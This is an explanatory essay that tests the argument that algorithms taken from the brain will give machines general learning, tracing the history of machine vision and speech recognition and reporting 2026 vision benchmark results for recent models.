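# Can Algorithms Taken from the Brain Produce General Learning? The Record in Vision, Speech and Driving

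## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence and the study of the brain have been linked from the start. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* (2024) traces their history from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on networks of idealised nerve cells to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, which learned from data instead of following explicit instructions. Computers now recognise faces, transcribe speech and drive cars, mostly with far larger networks of the same general kind. Some people conclude that engineers have been reproducing the brain one function at a time, and that the main one left is learning how to learn.

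This argument has several versions and no single author. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The brain's abilities come from algorithms, meaning definite procedures for processing information.
2. Machines have reproduced several of these abilities, such as seeing, recognising speech and driving.
3. They did so with algorithms taken from the brain.
4. What remains is learning to learn: getting faster or better at new tasks through experience of many earlier ones.
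5. So algorithms taken from the brain will give machines general learning, the ability to acquire a wide range of new skills, including ones their designers did not foresee.

None of the steps in the argument is ridiculous, but "taken from the brain" and "general learning" each have several meanings, so a reader can easily accept a premise in a weak sense and then draw the conclusion in a strong one.

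### Networks, weights and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple curve or threshold. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number, and f is the curve or threshold. One layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. A network for recognising animals takes in the brightness of each pixel in an image and produces scores for "cat" and "dog". If the weights are random, these scores have no meaningful connection to the animal in the image.

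Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error chosen by the engineer, the loss L, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low score. For each weight w, the computer calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss changes as w changes. It usually does this by backpropagation, which carries error signals from the output back through the layers. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over many examples.

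Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. The learner acts, receives a reward (such as points in a game) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Reward may come long after the action that earned it, so much of the difficulty is in working out which action deserves the credit. Engineers often combine the two methods by using a neural network to choose the actions and gradient descent to tune its weights.

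### Who holds which version

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil comes closest to endorsing the whole argument. Kurzweil (2006) counted about two dozen brain regions for which scientists had detailed models and simulations, including regions of the auditory cortex and the cerebellum, which he associates with forming skills. When researchers gave the auditory simulation the kind of listening tests that psychologists give to people, the results were very similar. Kurzweil (2007) linked such research to working technology, reporting that reverse-engineered early stages of hearing had brought "a big leap in performance" to his speech recogniser and that the MIT vision researcher Tomaso Poggio had told him of a similar gain in computer vision. In *How to Make a Mind*, Kurzweil (2013) added driving, citing Google's self-driving cars and Mobileye, a driver-warning system based partly on Poggio's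 model of vision. These are one enthusiast's recollections and examples, without measurements, so they are better evidence of what Kurzweil believes than that he is right.

Two dozen regions make up only part of the brain, and Kurzweil uses the size of the genome to argue that the rest is within reach. By the 2007 estimate, the whole human genome compresses to between 50 and 100 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word takes up. On this account, even the tangled-looking cerebellum is designed as one small module with four types of neuron, repeated ten billion times with some random variation. Kurzweil concludes that the remaining design work should be manageable. This does not quite follow, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from what it produces. A formula of a few letters generates the Mandelbrot set, Kurzweil's favourite illustration, but someone who had only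 the intricate picture would struggle to find the formula.

People who accept premise 1, that abilities come from algorithms, also disagree about how many algorithms there are. Granger's *Engines of the brain* (2005) proposed that each brain circuit contributes its own algorithm and that circuits combine to form further ones, much as a computer builds programs from a fixed set of instructions. In *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (2018), the MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo compared intelligence to a skyscraper whose floors are algorithms. He credited brain-like networks with transforming face recognition, speech recognition and driving, but traced all of these advances to new understanding of a single floor, visual perception. If he is right, many of the other algorithms may still need to be worked out.

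The rival view is that the brain uses one algorithm, or very few. Kurzweil told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that the whole neocortex, the part of the brain's folded outer layer (the cortex) that evolved with mammals, "runs the same algorithm" in roughly 300 million repeated modules. He forecast a working artificial brain by 2029. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has taught a more tentative version, the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, with which he is often associated. It draws on experiments in which brain tissue that normally handles one sense learned to handle another. Ng hopes the hypothesis is true, but he does not know whether the brain works this way and thinks nobody knows what the algorithm would be. He also rejects the inference that others draw from it, warning that rapid progress in systems that do one job may be little or no progress towards general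 intelligence.

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) goes much further than Ng. Cannell defines a universal learning machine as one that starts with a prior (what it assumes before seeing any data), an initial standard of what is good or bad for it, and a general learning procedure. It learns nearly everything else from experience. On this view, such a machine becomes a visual system if trained on images, a speech recogniser if trained on speech, and a driver if trained in a realistic driving simulator. This changes the role of premise 4, because learning produces the other abilities on the list instead of being the last of them. The machine then needs mostly computing power and the right training. One commenter on the essay objected that the deep learning of the day needed huge labelled datasets where people need few examples, which suggests that people start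 with much stronger priors. The objection is central because a brain with strong built-in assumptions contains a good deal besides its learning procedure.

Two reviews by working scientists give the argument more modest support. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, call the human brain the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. That is a good reason to study it, but they treat biological plausibility as a guide and not a requirement. They also deny that the brain learns by one global principle in a uniform network. They do list learning to learn among the problems they want neuroscience to help with, along with grasping physics intuitively, transferring knowledge to unfamiliar settings, and planning.

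Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) make the boldest statement of premise 3 in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. They trace the major leaps in AI to a common origin in neuroscience. But they think more remains to be solved than learning to learn. They want new principles from the brain to close gaps in physical action, learning, and the efficient use of energy and data.

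| | 1. Abilities come from algorithms | 2. Machines have reproduced several | 3. The algorithms came from the brain | 4. Learning to learn is what remains | 5. General learning will follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes, one across the neocortex | Yes | Yes, for early hearing and vision | Nearly: learning from few examples | Yes |
| Ng | Perhaps one or a few | Yes, one job at a time | No, artificial units are far too simple | Takes no position | A hope |
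| Cannell | Yes, one general learner | Yes | By resemblance more than descent | Learning is almost the whole of it | Yes, with enough computing power and training |
| Hassabis and colleagues | Yes, in interacting systems | Yes, for some tasks | In part, as ideas and leads | No, it is one gap among several | Neuroscience will speed the work |
| Zador and colleagues | Yes, in many circuits | In part | Yes | No | Only with further principles from the brain |

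Kurzweil's entry under premise 3 needs a qualification. In a later MIT lecture, *Future of Intelligence*, he told students that the human brain has no backpropagation and does not use deep learning. His team at Google still used deep learning inside its brain-like hierarchy because it was available and it worked. Cannell also concedes that backpropagation is not biologically plausible, but points to the similarity between the features networks learn and those in the cortex. The two strongest believers in the conclusion therefore both accept that the learning rule behind recent successes did not come from the brain.

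### Copied, inspired, converged

A brain-derived algorithm is a computing procedure whose design draws at least partly on findings about brains. How much it draws on them varies widely, and three terms help distinguish the cases.

An algorithm is *copied* if its designers took it from measured circuits. The clearest example comes from the fruit fly, whose brain researchers have mapped (roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections). Zador and colleagues report that early simulations based on the map produced biologically plausible patterns of movement.

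An algorithm is *inspired* if biology loosely suggested it. For example, when a rat rests after running a maze, its brain replays the sequence of activity from the run. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017) describes how DeepMind borrowed this idea for DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN stored some of its past experience and reused it later for training. It kept that experience in ordinary computer memory, which isn't wired like a rat's brain.

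An algorithm has *converged* with the brain if engineers found it first and neuroscientists later saw something like it in brains. One example is temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts each prediction of reward using the next prediction, without waiting for the reward itself. Neuroscientists later noticed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern that closely resembles the method's error signal. The example is imperfect because psychology inspired the method, which, as Hassabis and colleagues point out, developed alongside research on how animals learn to associate one event with another.

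These distinctions reveal a problem in the workshop's history. Zador and colleagues write that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto formalised the dopamine signal independently, but contradict this by counting it among the insights that engineers extracted from specific findings in neuroscience. They also include the attention mechanism of transformers, the networks behind most current language models, on the grounds that the brain too must direct its resources selectively, which is a very loose connection. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, examined such claims and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain while ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

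Whether engineers copied a method from the brain, took hints from it or converged on the same method independently affects what we should expect next. If they copied working parts, more brain research should yield more working parts. If they only took hints, they had to supply most of the solution themselves and may have to do so again. If they converged on the brain's method, it is probably sound, since evolution also found it, but they found it without studying the brain. Someone could fairly take that as a reason to expect general learning from engineering alone.

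### What counts as general learning

People use "general learning" for at least three abilities, and a machine can have one without the others.

The most familiar meaning is skill at many tasks. One counts what a system can do, regardless of how long it trained or how much data it used. A language model, a large neural network trained to predict text, does very well by this standard because it can pass a medical licensing exam and write software.

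Acquiring new skills quickly is a separate matter. It depends on sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level. In the MIT lecture, Kurzweil quoted a motto of the field, "life begins at a billion examples", and contrasted it with people, who may learn from being told something once or twice. He saw this as the remaining human advantage. Hassabis and colleagues give the example of a driver who can handle an unfamiliar car. The driver does not start from nothing, so a fair comparison has to account for what each learner already knows.

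Continual learning means learning after deployment without erasing what the system learned before. A physician improves with every patient, whereas an AI model, Zador and colleagues write, is generally frozen when training ends. To get round this, engineers let models look up documents, give them more text to work from, or train them further on new data. Zador and colleagues regard all of these as workarounds, because looking something up does not change what the model knows in the long run and further training tends to damage older knowledge. Someone who counts the use of stored information as learning will think the gap is smaller.

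Premise 4 is about learning to learn, which bears most directly on how fast a machine acquires skills. A machine could learn new tasks very quickly and still forget each one when the session ended, or it could learn quickly only within a narrow family of tasks. So even complete success on premise 4 would leave part of the conclusion unproved, unless "general learning" means only fast learning.

### Would the brain's algorithms be enough alone?

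The conclusion sometimes takes a stronger form, that brain-derived algorithms *alone* will produce general learning. This can be read as a claim about a complete copy of the brain. If the brain's abilities come from its algorithms, a machine that ran all of them, connected in the same way, would learn as a brain does. This is close to true by definition, although the copy would still need a body, or a good simulation of one, and something to learn from. Zador and colleagues stress that a wiring diagram cannot produce behaviour by itself. Their roadmap projects a coarse copy of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, within five years and a functional copy of the human brain in around twenty.

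The dispute is over whether the algorithms that researchers have extracted from the brain so far, or will extract soon, are enough to produce general learning. A complete copy of a brain would not settle this, since one can duplicate a thing without understanding how it works. The research group AI Impacts summarizes a reply to Kurzweil by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. In that summary, Allen lists separate routes to the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch. He thought the detailed understanding unlikely by 2045. An argument from the success of machine vision concerns understanding the brain, so the fact that a perfect duplicate would work does not support it.

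Kurzweil, the most famous supporter of taking algorithms from the brain, would combine them with other methods, so his case does not require them to be sufficient alone. In *One Half an Argument*, part of an exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, he called reverse engineering a critical source of knowledge but not the only route, and said researchers combine it with other approaches. The artificial mind he sketched in 2013 includes conventional databases, hand-written scientific methods, and a module that constantly checks its beliefs for contradictions, which he says human brains lack.

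### Where the evidence bears

The engineering histories of machine vision, speech recognition and self-driving cars test premise 3, because they record where the working algorithms came from. The performance of deployed systems, above all cars on public roads, tests premise 2. Experiments on brains bear on premise 1 and on the dispute between one algorithm and many. The evidence on premise 4 comes from studies of animals and machines that learn to learn, and from contests between machines and people at tasks new to both. Controlled trials, in which researchers swap a brain-inspired component for an ordinary one and measure the difference, can show whether borrowing from the brain improves performance, which histories cannot. The evidence for the step from the premises to the conclusion is mostly extrapolation, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the whole brain's computing power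 from that of the retina.

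## Machine vision: what came from the brain and what did not

Machine vision is the best case for premise 3, that the working algorithms came from the brain. Its history runs from recordings in cats in the 1950s to the neural network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012 by a wide margin. Zador and colleagues describe a single line of descent, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped the hierarchy of the visual cortex, and Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun translated it into the convolutional network. This account is roughly right, but the engineers also added things that nobody had found in a brain, and some of these additions contributed a great deal to the networks' performance.

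### From cat cortex to the neocognitron

Hubel and Wiesel used electrodes to record from one neuron at a time in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and bars of light on a screen. The primary visual cortex is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each neuron responded only to light in its own small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. In 1959 they described simple cells, whose receptive fields have excitatory regions, where light makes the cell fire more, beside inhibitory regions, where light makes it fire less. If the excitatory region is a long narrow strip, the cell responds best to a bar of light at the same angle, because a bar at any other angle spills onto the inhibitory regions on either side.

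Three years later Hubel and Wiesel described complex cells, which respond to a bar at a particular angle anywhere within a wider area. They suggested that each complex cell takes its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions, and fires when any of them does. They inferred this wiring from the cells' responses and did not trace it, so nobody who built on the idea could have copied a measured circuit.

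Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the proposal into a computer model, the neocognitron, in 1980. It alternates two kinds of layer. Each unit in the first kind detects a feature, such as a short stroke at a certain angle, at one position. Each unit in the second kind responds when any of several neighbouring detectors responds, so it still responds if the stroke shifts slightly. Fukushima stacked these pairs of layers so that later detectors could combine strokes into corners and corners into whole digits.

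Hubel and Wiesel's work inspired the model's small receptive fields, alternating layers and hierarchy. Fukushima devised its learning method himself. He arranged the detectors for each feature in a sheet covering the image and gave them all identical weights. The program strengthened the connections of the detector that responded most strongly to a pattern, then made the same change to all the others in the sheet. This is easy in software, but neurons at different positions have separate physical connections, and nobody had observed a whole sheet of neurons copying a change in one of them.

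### Convolution and its arithmetic

In 1989, LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept Fukushima's layered design but replaced his learning rule with backpropagation. They trained their network on labelled images of handwritten digits from US mail, and it became the first practical convolutional network.

Convolution means sliding one small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position, the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3 by 3 filter might have (−1, 0, 1) in each row. On a patch where every pixel has brightness 5, each row gives −5 + 0 + 5 = 0, so the total is 0. If the left and middle columns are black (0) and the right column has brightness 5, each row gives 5 and the total is 15. This filter picks out vertical edges with the dark side on the left, much as some simple cells do. The weights start out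 random and take their final values in training, so engineers do not choose them.

For a 5 by 5 filter, the output at row i and column j is

y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b)·x(i + a, j + b) + c),

where x is the image, w is the filter, c is one extra adjustable number, f is the unit's curve or threshold, and the sum runs over a and b from 0 to 4. The important feature of the formula is that w does not depend on i or j. The network uses the same 25 weights everywhere in the image.

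This saves an enormous number of weights. A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 32 by 32 image at 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions in each direction, so it produces a map of 28 × 28 = 784 units. The image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. Leaving out the extra number c, there are three ways to connect the two:

| Connections | Calculation | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit to every pixel | 784 × 1,024 | 802,816 |
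| Each unit to its own 5 by 5 patch, with its own weights | 784 × 25 | 19,600 |
| Each unit to its own 5 by 5 patch, with one shared filter | 1 × 25 | 25 |

Keeping the connections local cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 41, and sharing the weights cuts it by a further factor of 784. A real layer has several filters, each with its own map, but even six filters need only 150 weights. Sharing also reduces the amount of training data the network needs, because every patch of every training image helps to set each filter's 25 weights. It also lets a network that has learned to detect a stroke in one corner detect it in all the others. Sharing does not reduce the computation, since the machine still does 19,600 multiplications for each map.

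LeCun's 1989 network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable numbers. It learned from 7,291 digits and misread about 5% of some 2,000 new ones. Its local filters and hierarchy came from biology through Fukushima's work. The shared weights, which Fukushima had introduced without a biological model, were engineering, as were backpropagation and the use of labelled examples.

### Does weight sharing contradict the cortex?

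Gershman, who doubts that AI has learned much from the brain, centres his argument about vision on weight sharing, in which every unit in a map uses the same filter, so their receptive fields are shifted copies of one another. Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper describes much more varied receptive fields. Some simple cells had a long narrow centre with broad flanks, while others had a large centre with slit-shaped flanks. Some had lopsided flanks, and some had only two regions. Receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, a wide range, since the sharpest part of the visual field covers about 1 degree. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye and nine to either. Their 1974 study showed that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze.

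Gershman grants that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks. But he argues that the networks contradicted the biological data from the beginning, and that their least biological assumption made the method practical.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A convolutional layer contains many filters with different shapes, so recording from a few dozen of its units at random would also reveal a mixture. Variation among 45 cells at different places does not show that each place lacks the full set of shapes. The 1974 result is stronger evidence, because a standard convolutional network treats the middle and the edge of an image alike, and the cortex plainly does not. Gershman's objection is therefore sound, but it rests mostly on the 1974 result.

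People who credit biology, as Zador and colleagues do, can accept the objection and still consider biology's contribution decisive, because engineering always simplifies what it borrows. MIT's James DiCarlo argues that many possible algorithms could account for a single ability, so engineers working without biological measurements face a very hard search, and even a rough hint might help a lot. On this view, Hubel and Wiesel pointed engineers to small filters arranged in a hierarchy, and weight sharing was a refinement. Several speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) similarly credited the brain's architecture for networks from the perceptron to convolutional networks.

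Gershman also answers this. A brain has countless details, and researchers cannot tell from recordings alone which ones matter for recognising objects. They need a theory of the task before they can decide to keep the hierarchy and ignore, say, the preference for one eye. Fukushima's work fits this description. The title of his 1980 paper describes a mechanism of pattern recognition "unaffected by shift in position", and that goal explains both what he took from Hubel and Wiesel and where he departed from them. It seems that biology supplied the outline of the solution and that an engineering goal determined which parts of biology to use.

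### Data, processors and the 2012 breakthrough

Convolutional networks read digits well, but they took more than two decades to dominate the recognition of ordinary photographs. The turning point was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected ones and about 60 million weights. They trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors, using 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. The ImageNet contest allowed five guesses per picture from a list of 1,000 categories. Their entry, which averaged several such networks, missed the right answer on 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

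DiCarlo presents 2012 as a victory for combining science with engineering, in which researchers built brain-like networks whose units responded like the neurons scientists had measured. This describes some models of vision better than it describes AlexNet, whose designers trained it only to give the right labels and never fitted it to recordings from neurons. DiCarlo gave a different account at the National Academies workshop six years later. He said that decades of anatomy had mapped the connections between visual areas in monkeys but had failed to explain how those areas process information. Around 2013 his group used tools from AI engineering to fill in what its models were missing, so by then engineering was helping neuroscience.

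Nearly all the differences between AlexNet and LeCun's network were engineering: far more pictures, far faster processors, a simpler threshold that sped up training, and switching off units at random so that the network could not rely too heavily on any of them. In one new part inspired by biology, Krizhevsky and his colleagues made strongly active units damp the response of others at the same position, loosely imitating how real neurons inhibit their neighbours. This lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, but two years later Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford tried the same component in a deeper network and found no benefit. There was better evidence for the hierarchy, since removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers lowered the accuracy of its first guess by about two percentage points.

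### Vision transformers

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed much of what was left of the biological design. They took the transformer, which other Google researchers had developed for translating text, and applied it to images with as few changes as they could.

The vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and with three colour values per pixel, each patch amounts to 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a table of learned weights, then adds learned numbers that mark the patch's position. At the start of training, the position numbers contain no information about which patches are neighbours. In each of the following layers, the network updates every patch with information from all the patches, giving more weight to those that match it well under a learned rule. Each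 layer therefore has 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairings, and the network typically scores each one in several ways. Opposite corners of the picture can influence each other in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network that influence spreads gradually through many layers.

The new networks did slightly worse than convolutional ones of similar size when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but as well or better when trained on about 300 million. So the assumption that nearby pixels belong together helps when data are scarce, but a network with enough data can learn it.

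A vision transformer keeps the convolutional network's weight sharing, applying the same weights to every patch, even though this assumption contradicts the cortex. Dosovitskiy and his colleagues dropped the local receptive fields that widen from layer to layer, which came from Hubel and Wiesel. This counts against the view that the biological part of the convolutional network was what made it work.

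The parts of machine vision that came from biology, such as local windows and hierarchy, can still be useful. In 2021 researchers at Microsoft put both back into a vision transformer, largely to save computation. A year later, a team from Meta and Berkeley showed that a purely convolutional network with up-to-date training methods could match that design. Engineers now choose between these designs based on computation and data. For example, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek takes in pictures through a 32-layer vision transformer, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*. The parts added for vision have about half a billion weights and feed a language network of 284 billion, so they make up less than 0.2% of the whole.

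Fukushima said he was building on Hubel and Wiesel, and the structure of his model supports this. But history happened only once, so this case can't show whether engineers needed neuroscience to find the idea. In 1963 Lawrence Roberts at MIT was already finding edges in photographs by comparing pixels within a 2 by 2 window that moved across the image, which amounts to a small filter with shared weights. His work makes independent invention plausible, though a single edge detector is much simpler than a trained hierarchy of them.

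Vision transformers show that a machine can now recognise objects without built-in convolution, but not that the field would have reached this point without it, because the success of convolutional networks in 2012 attracted much of the money and talent that later went into transformers. The neuroscientist and engineer Ankit Patel told the National Academies workshop that building powerful models no longer requires insights from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. That could be true even if earlier models owed a great deal to neuroscience. Zador and colleagues reply that none of the major designs, from perceptrons to transformers, emerged from scaling up an earlier one. Somebody did have to think of each design, but that doesn't mean the next one has to come from the brain. Patel himself sees promise in studying how people learn from so few examples, which could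 yield more efficient algorithms.

### How well machines see in 2026

Whether machines have reproduced seeing at all, as premise 2 says, depends heavily on the task.

Machines had passed people at naming objects in photographs by 2015, when a Microsoft network missed the right label on 3.57% of ImageNet pictures, against about 5.1% for a person who had practised on the same test. The test partly measured knowledge, since its categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog and most people cannot tell that many apart.

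Machines have since overtaken people on a test of reading scientific charts. When researchers introduced the test, CharXiv, in 2024, people answered 80.5% of its reasoning questions correctly and the best model 47.1%. Kimi (2026), the model-making arm of China's Moonshot AI, reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.9%, or 93.5% when it could write and run Python programs. Charts from professional work are harder. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports scores of 71.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Chartography, a test that uses survival curves, contour maps and other specialised graphics. Without a human score for comparison, we can't tell whether the models read such charts better than the professionals who use them.

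Models also do badly on some visual tasks that small children can do. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on 388 questions that need as little language or knowledge as possible. They took about 100 sample images from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, searched the internet for similar ones, and selected by hand from some 4,000 candidates. Two experts reviewed each answer independently and had to agree on it. The questions cover four skills: spotting fine differences, following lines and paths, understanding three-dimensional shapes, and recognising patterns. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and in a pilot study with children it scored about 20% lower than six-year-olds.

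On some tasks, the models did far worse than people. People scored 100% at counting blocks in a three-dimensional stack, while the best model scored 20.5%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. At finding two identical figures, people scored 80% and the best model 26.5%. On a task that involved connecting lines, people scored 89.5% and Gemini 13.2%. Chen and colleagues report that models often lost track of a curve where it crossed another, and could not mentally rotate or rearrange a solid shape.

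They argue that these models rely on language to make up for weak vision. A child can trace a winding line with a finger, but a model that answers in text has to turn the line into something like a description, and much of its shape is hard to put into words. To test this, they adapted 280 of the questions for image generators, which could draw the path or circle the odd one out. The generators showed promising gains at following lines and spotting fine differences but were still unreliable. The difficulty therefore seems to lie partly in putting the answer into words and partly in vision itself.

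These scores went out of date within months. Kimi's July table lists Claude Fable 5 at 90.5% on BabyVision and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.9%, both with Python. In August, Alibaba's Qwen team reported results with and without the ability to run code, which show how much running code helps.

| | Without code (%) | With code (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1 | | Chen and colleagues |
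| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7 | | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4 | | The Decoder |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 | | 85.7 | Kimi |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.9 | Kimi |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5 | Kimi |

In about six months, the gap between adults and the best model in these tests shrank from 44.4 points to 3.6. If six-year-olds scored about 20% above Gemini 3 Pro, they got between 60% and 70%, whether "20%" means 20 points or a fifth more. In that case, the summer's models with code had probably overtaken them. The older BabyVision results are outdated as evidence that machines cannot do what a small child does.

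Part of the improvement came from running code, which raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 20 points. A program can enlarge part of a picture, measure distances or follow a line pixel by pixel, so the model can get the right answer without seeing the scene as a child would. This can fairly be counted as success if the aim is only to do the task, but it gives less support to the view that engineers are reproducing the visual system, because writing a program to inspect an image is not a method taken from the visual cortex. Even without code, Qwen3.8-27B scored more than twice as much as its predecessor Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size. Better general vision may explain that, but so may practice on similar puzzles. The BabyVision questions have been public since January, and Chen and colleagues collected another 1,400 examples to study the effects of training.

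Models score lower on other tests. ZeroBench is a set of visual puzzles that its makers designed in early 2025 to be too hard for every model then available. Claude Fable 5 solved 23% of them at least once in five attempts, and 46% when it could use Python. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of elementary visual skills, the best of five models scored 59.7%. The Kimi report gives no human score for either test, so these results show that machine vision is still unreliable at some tasks, but not how far it falls short of human vision.

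## Speech recognition: hearing research, statistics and data

Speech recognition supports premise 3, that the working algorithms came from the brain, less strongly than machine vision does. Hearing research gave engineers a good way to prepare sound for recognition, and most systems still use it. The rest came mainly from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and later from huge collections of recordings.

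### The mel scale

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. Most recognisers cut this signal into short overlapping slices and measure the energy in each slice at different frequencies. Engineers used studies of human hearing to decide how finely to divide those frequencies.

In 1937 the Harvard psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens and two colleagues asked listeners to adjust one tone until it sounded half as high as another. From such judgements they built the mel scale, on which equal steps sound equally large. A common formula for it is

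m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700),

where f is the frequency in hertz and m the pitch in mels. At 1,000 Hz the logarithm is about 0.385, which gives 1,000 mels. At 4,000 Hz it is about 0.827, which gives 2,146 mels, so a tone with four times the frequency sounds only about twice as high. Recognisers space their frequency bands evenly in mels, which makes the bands narrow at the low end and wide at the high end.

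In the terms used for vision, hearing inspired this step. The mel scale summarises what listeners reported and was not derived from a circuit, although the inner ear also gives low frequencies more space. In 1980 Steven Davis and Paul Mermelstein compared several ways of summarising speech and got the best results with mel-spaced bands, recognising 96.5% of one speaker's words and 95.0% of another's. This fits Kurzweil's recollection that a model of early hearing improved his recogniser.

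The mel scale still improved speech recognition decades later. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM improved a network by adding information from a second one. They noticed that the second network used mel bands and the first did not. Giving the first network the mel bands directly produced the same gain, cutting its word error rate from 7.7% to 7.2% on one test and from 13.8% to 12.7% on another.

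Current systems can do without mel bands. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, from 2020, takes in the raw signal and learns its own filters. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) report that wav2vec 2.0 gets 97.8% of words right on clean audiobook recordings, against 98.3% for Nvidia's Parakeet, which uses mel bands. Most of the leading open systems still use them. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ranked 86 systems on English, and the best one built on a network like wav2vec came 53rd. That system also handles more than 1,600 languages, so its low rank may have little to do with mel bands.

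### Choosing the likeliest words

The first successful approach treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist who took over IBM's new speech group in 1972, had written his doctoral thesis on such problems. As Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, tells it, the task was to find the word sequence W that is most probable given the sound A. By Bayes' rule,

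P(W | A) = P(W) × P(A | W) / P(A).

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W with the largest P(W) × P(A | W). The first factor, given by the language model, is how likely someone is to say those words. The second, given by the acoustic model, is how likely those words are to produce that sound.

Suppose that a recording fits "we ate I scream" slightly better than "we ate ice cream", with acoustic probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002. If the language model gives the first sentence a probability of one in ten million and the second one in ten thousand, the products are 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. The recogniser picks ice cream by a factor of almost 700. (These numbers are invented, and real ones are far smaller.)

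A hidden Markov model supplies P(A | W). It represents a word as a chain of states, which correspond roughly to successive parts of its sounds. Every hundredth of a second the model either stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities, and each state has its own probabilities of producing various sounds. When someone speaks slowly, the model stays in each state for longer. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the sounds. To find the most probable sequence of states, it keeps only the most probable path to each state at each step, so it doesn't have to list every possible sequence.

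For P(W), Jelinek's group used trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it. They divided the number of times a three-word sequence appeared in a large body of text by the number of times its first two words did. This has an obvious flaw: a perfectly good sequence that never appeared in the text gets a probability of zero, and the recogniser can never output it. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of pairs and single words:

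P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃),

where each f is an observed frequency and the λ's are weights that add up to one. The group's system of the 1980s, Tangora, handled 5,000 words but needed separate training for each speaker, who had to pause between words.

### Jelinek and the linguists

IBM's managers had assumed the project would need linguists and lent it three. When the group moved from artificial sentences to real office correspondence, one of the linguists, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar". He never did, and the group counted trigrams instead.

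The National Academy of Engineering's *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* (2011) repeats Jelinek's famous joke that every time he fired a linguist, his payroll went down and his recogniser improved. Jelinek himself said that the linguists just went back to their old department. Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010) reports that his favourite adjective for trigrams was "moronic". The group was sure that a grammatical model would do better, and in 1987 it commissioned a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked by hand, so that it could extract the grammar by statistics too.

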